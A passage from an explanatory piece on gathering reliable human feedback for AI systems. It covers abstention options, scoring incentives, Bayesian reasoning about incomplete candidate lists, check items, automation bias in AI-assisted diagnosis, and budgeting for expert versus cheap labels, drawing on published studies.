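Asking participants to select the wrong words worked no better than asking for a plain yes or no, and it took longer. But the test used only ten clips, and the models' prompts included the human feedback, so the results partly reflect how well the models could process each format. The participants could also see for themselves what happened in the clips, so the study provides little evidence about raters who know less than the system. For those raters, the main benefit of naming an error is that somebody else can check it.

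### "No error found" and "cannot tell"

A rater who reports no errors may have checked every step, or may not have understood the solution at all. Sun and colleagues' annotators sometimes found no errors in a solution whose final answer was wrong. The researchers used an answer key to find and remove these solutions, which they would otherwise have recorded as correct.

A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In Yeadon and colleagues' main study, 24 of the 154 physics solutions with right answers contained a false step. Raters should therefore judge the answer and the reasoning separately.

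A better form would let raters say "I found this error", "I checked every step and each one is right", "I found no error" or "I can't tell". Only a rater who has checked every step has confirmed the reasoning. "I found no error" is weaker evidence, especially from raters who often miss errors. Recchia and colleagues' participants often missed them, and doing research made these participants, on average, more confident in wrong answers.

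Raters will admit that they can't tell only if doing so costs them less than a bad guess. Suppose they gain one point for a right verdict, lose c points for a wrong one and get nothing for "I can't tell". A rater with probability p of being right expects this score from giving a verdict:

p − c(1 − p)

The score is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, raters should give a verdict whenever they are more than 50% sure, so they will almost never abstain on a yes-or-no question. If c is 3, they should be more than 75% sure. Jain and colleagues offered the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as an error. That is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but a developer who wants to know what raters don't know should encourage them to use the option when they are unsure and not count it as an error.

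Raters can also abstain too often. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some people never declared a tie, while others declared one in 26% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group, perhaps because they overlooked real differences. A tie can mean either "equally good" or "I can't tell", so it would help to record the two separately.

Raters will probably abstain most often on hard questions. If developers drop the questions raters abstained on, the remaining labels will make raters look more reliable than they are. It is better to pass those questions to someone who knows more.

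Raters should also give their confidence for each claim. Someone checking an answer about a medicine may be 95% sure that the dose is right but have no idea whether the study it cites exists. An overall confidence of 60% would hide both facts. The rule-out procedure for police lineups similarly gets more information from witnesses by asking about each face.

### When the right answer may not be on the list

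Suppose an AI system suggests four possible causes for a patient's symptoms, and a different specialist judges each one. Each specialist rejects a correct cause 10% of the time and accepts a wrong one 40% of the time. The cardiologist accepts heart disease, and the other three reject the causes they judged.

If exactly one candidate is right, and all four were equally likely beforehand, there are two ways this could have happened:

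- Heart disease is right, the cardiologist passed it, and the others rejected three wrong answers. The probability of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.6³ = 0.1944.
- Another candidate is right and its specialist wrongly rejected it, while the cardiologist wrongly passed heart disease and the other two specialists were correct. The probability is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.0144. Any of three candidates could be the right one, which makes 0.0432 in total.

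The probability that heart disease is right is therefore 0.1944 / (0.1944 + 0.0432), or about 0.82.

But the real cause may not be on the list. If so, the cardiologist wrongly passed heart disease and the others correctly rejected their candidates, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.0864. If this case was as likely beforehand as each candidate being right, the probability of heart disease falls to 0.1944 / (0.1944 + 0.0432 + 0.0864), or 0.60. If there was an even chance beforehand that the real cause was not on the list, it falls to 0.33.

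Making the other specialists more reliable has limited benefit if the right answer may not be on the list. If they could rule out their candidates with certainty, heart disease would be certain on a complete list. But if "none of them" had started out as likely as each candidate, heart disease would be only 69% likely, because the cardiologist approves so many wrong answers. A second cardiologist's independent approval would do more, raising the probability from 60% to 77% even if the other specialists were no more reliable than before. Elimination confirms an answer only when people know that the right one is on the list. Yin and colleagues' specialist protocol could rely on elimination because it used exam questions with one right option.

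Adding "none of these" to the form helps, but raters' mistakes still matter. If "none of these" again started out as likely as each candidate, and all four specialists rejected their candidates, there would still be a 40% chance that one of the four candidates was right.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, since both answers can be wrong. If a system answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, two independent attempts will both be wrong 49% of the time. A rater who has to choose will then prefer one wrong answer to another, perhaps because it is better written.

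Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for such cases in Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection of human preferences between AI responses. They compared the raters' preferences with those of eight reward models, AI models trained to predict what people prefer. For about 26% of the pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the rater. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

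Reward models can be wrong too, so three people re-examined 160 of the pairs, this time with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". They often chose "both are bad" for pairs from the harmlessness part of the collection, for example when both responses gave harmful advice. Yeh and colleagues recommend offering this option from the start. They also cleaned the data by removing some pairs and reversing some labels. A model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original in 77% of comparisons, but these were judged by another AI model, which may have favored the same kinds of responses as the reward models.

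### Test items with known answers

The specialist example used known error rates. Developers can estimate these rates for real raters by hiding test items among the ordinary ones. The test items must include right answers as well as wrong ones, or a rater who rejects everything will look perfect. There must also be many of them, because if a rater passes 8 of 20 wrong test answers, the true rate at which they pass wrong answers could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

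Many projects use check questions only to catch people who aren't paying attention. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave each annotator two check questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot group had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of them. Those who saw an AI model's suggestions did not fail at a significantly different rate, even though the suggestions strongly influenced their other answers. To detect that kind of influence, some check questions should come with a wrong suggestion.

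The answer key also needs checking. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A rater who rightly rejected those answers would have been marked wrong. Developers can avoid disputed answers by inserting errors into sound work, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that such errors may not resemble the ones AI models make.

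### The rater's view before the AI's

People who know the least are often the most easily swayed by an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

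*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern. On scans where an AI system wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the system and 23% with it, while very experienced readers were unaffected. Each group made only 30 such readings with the system and 30 without it.

A simple precaution is to record the rater's view first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI system's findings agreed with the system less, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer overall, and they rarely changed their minds. Because the system was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings from the start did slightly better.

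*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) also found no overall benefit from having doctors assess a case before seeing the AI system's analysis. The 70 doctors scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the system, doctors scored 75%. Those who saw the analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second.

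Recording the rater's view first may not lead to the best final decision, but a developer collecting feedback needs evidence that doesn't come from the system itself. Suppose an AI system is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, a rater is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, their answer is 87.5% likely to be right. If the rater copies the system instead, that figure stays at 75%.

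Raters who copy the system's suggestions can also make it look better than it is. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose significantly.

Recording raters' views before and after they see the AI system's view also shows how much it changed them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after AI feedback when the system was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a design that also asks for people's confidence at both stages. The AI system's view can still be useful after raters have given their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw an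 AI model's labels only after giving their own, and the model sometimes caught things they had missed.

Raters who can't answer a question can still write down the conditions a right answer must meet. For a program, that might be a few inputs and the outputs they should produce. The AI checker should also work without seeing the rater's assessment. When Everett and colleagues' system received the doctor's assessment along with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it made its list first.

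### When to use a machine check

If an exact check exists, such as a program that verifies a proof, raters should rely on it to determine whether the steps are right. They can then concentrate on whether the proof answers the right question.

When no exact check is available, developers can send each question to human raters or an AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. Jain and colleagues tried this with AI-written sentences. Individual raters judged 75.1% of them correctly, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, the majority vote was more accurate (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the raters' verdicts only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving raters web evidence raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain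 may be slightly smaller on new ones.

Rejections become less trustworthy as the system improves. The specialists in the example are six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If they judge answers one at a time, most of their rejections will be correct only when the system is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that accuracy, a rejection that doesn't identify an error shouldn't overrule the system, but one that does may still be worth checking.

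Developers also have to decide how much to spend on experts. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this on simple language tasks, assuming that an accurate label costs $1 and a less reliable one costs 10 cents. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with $1,024 or more. With $256 to $512, training on many cheap labels and then on some accurate ones worked best.

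More capable models needed fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, reached 92% on a general knowledge test after training on just ten accurate labels. The cheap labels in these experiments came from weaker AI models, not people, so the exact budgets may not apply to human raters. But if raters all miss the same persuasive errors, buying more of their labels won't correct those errors.
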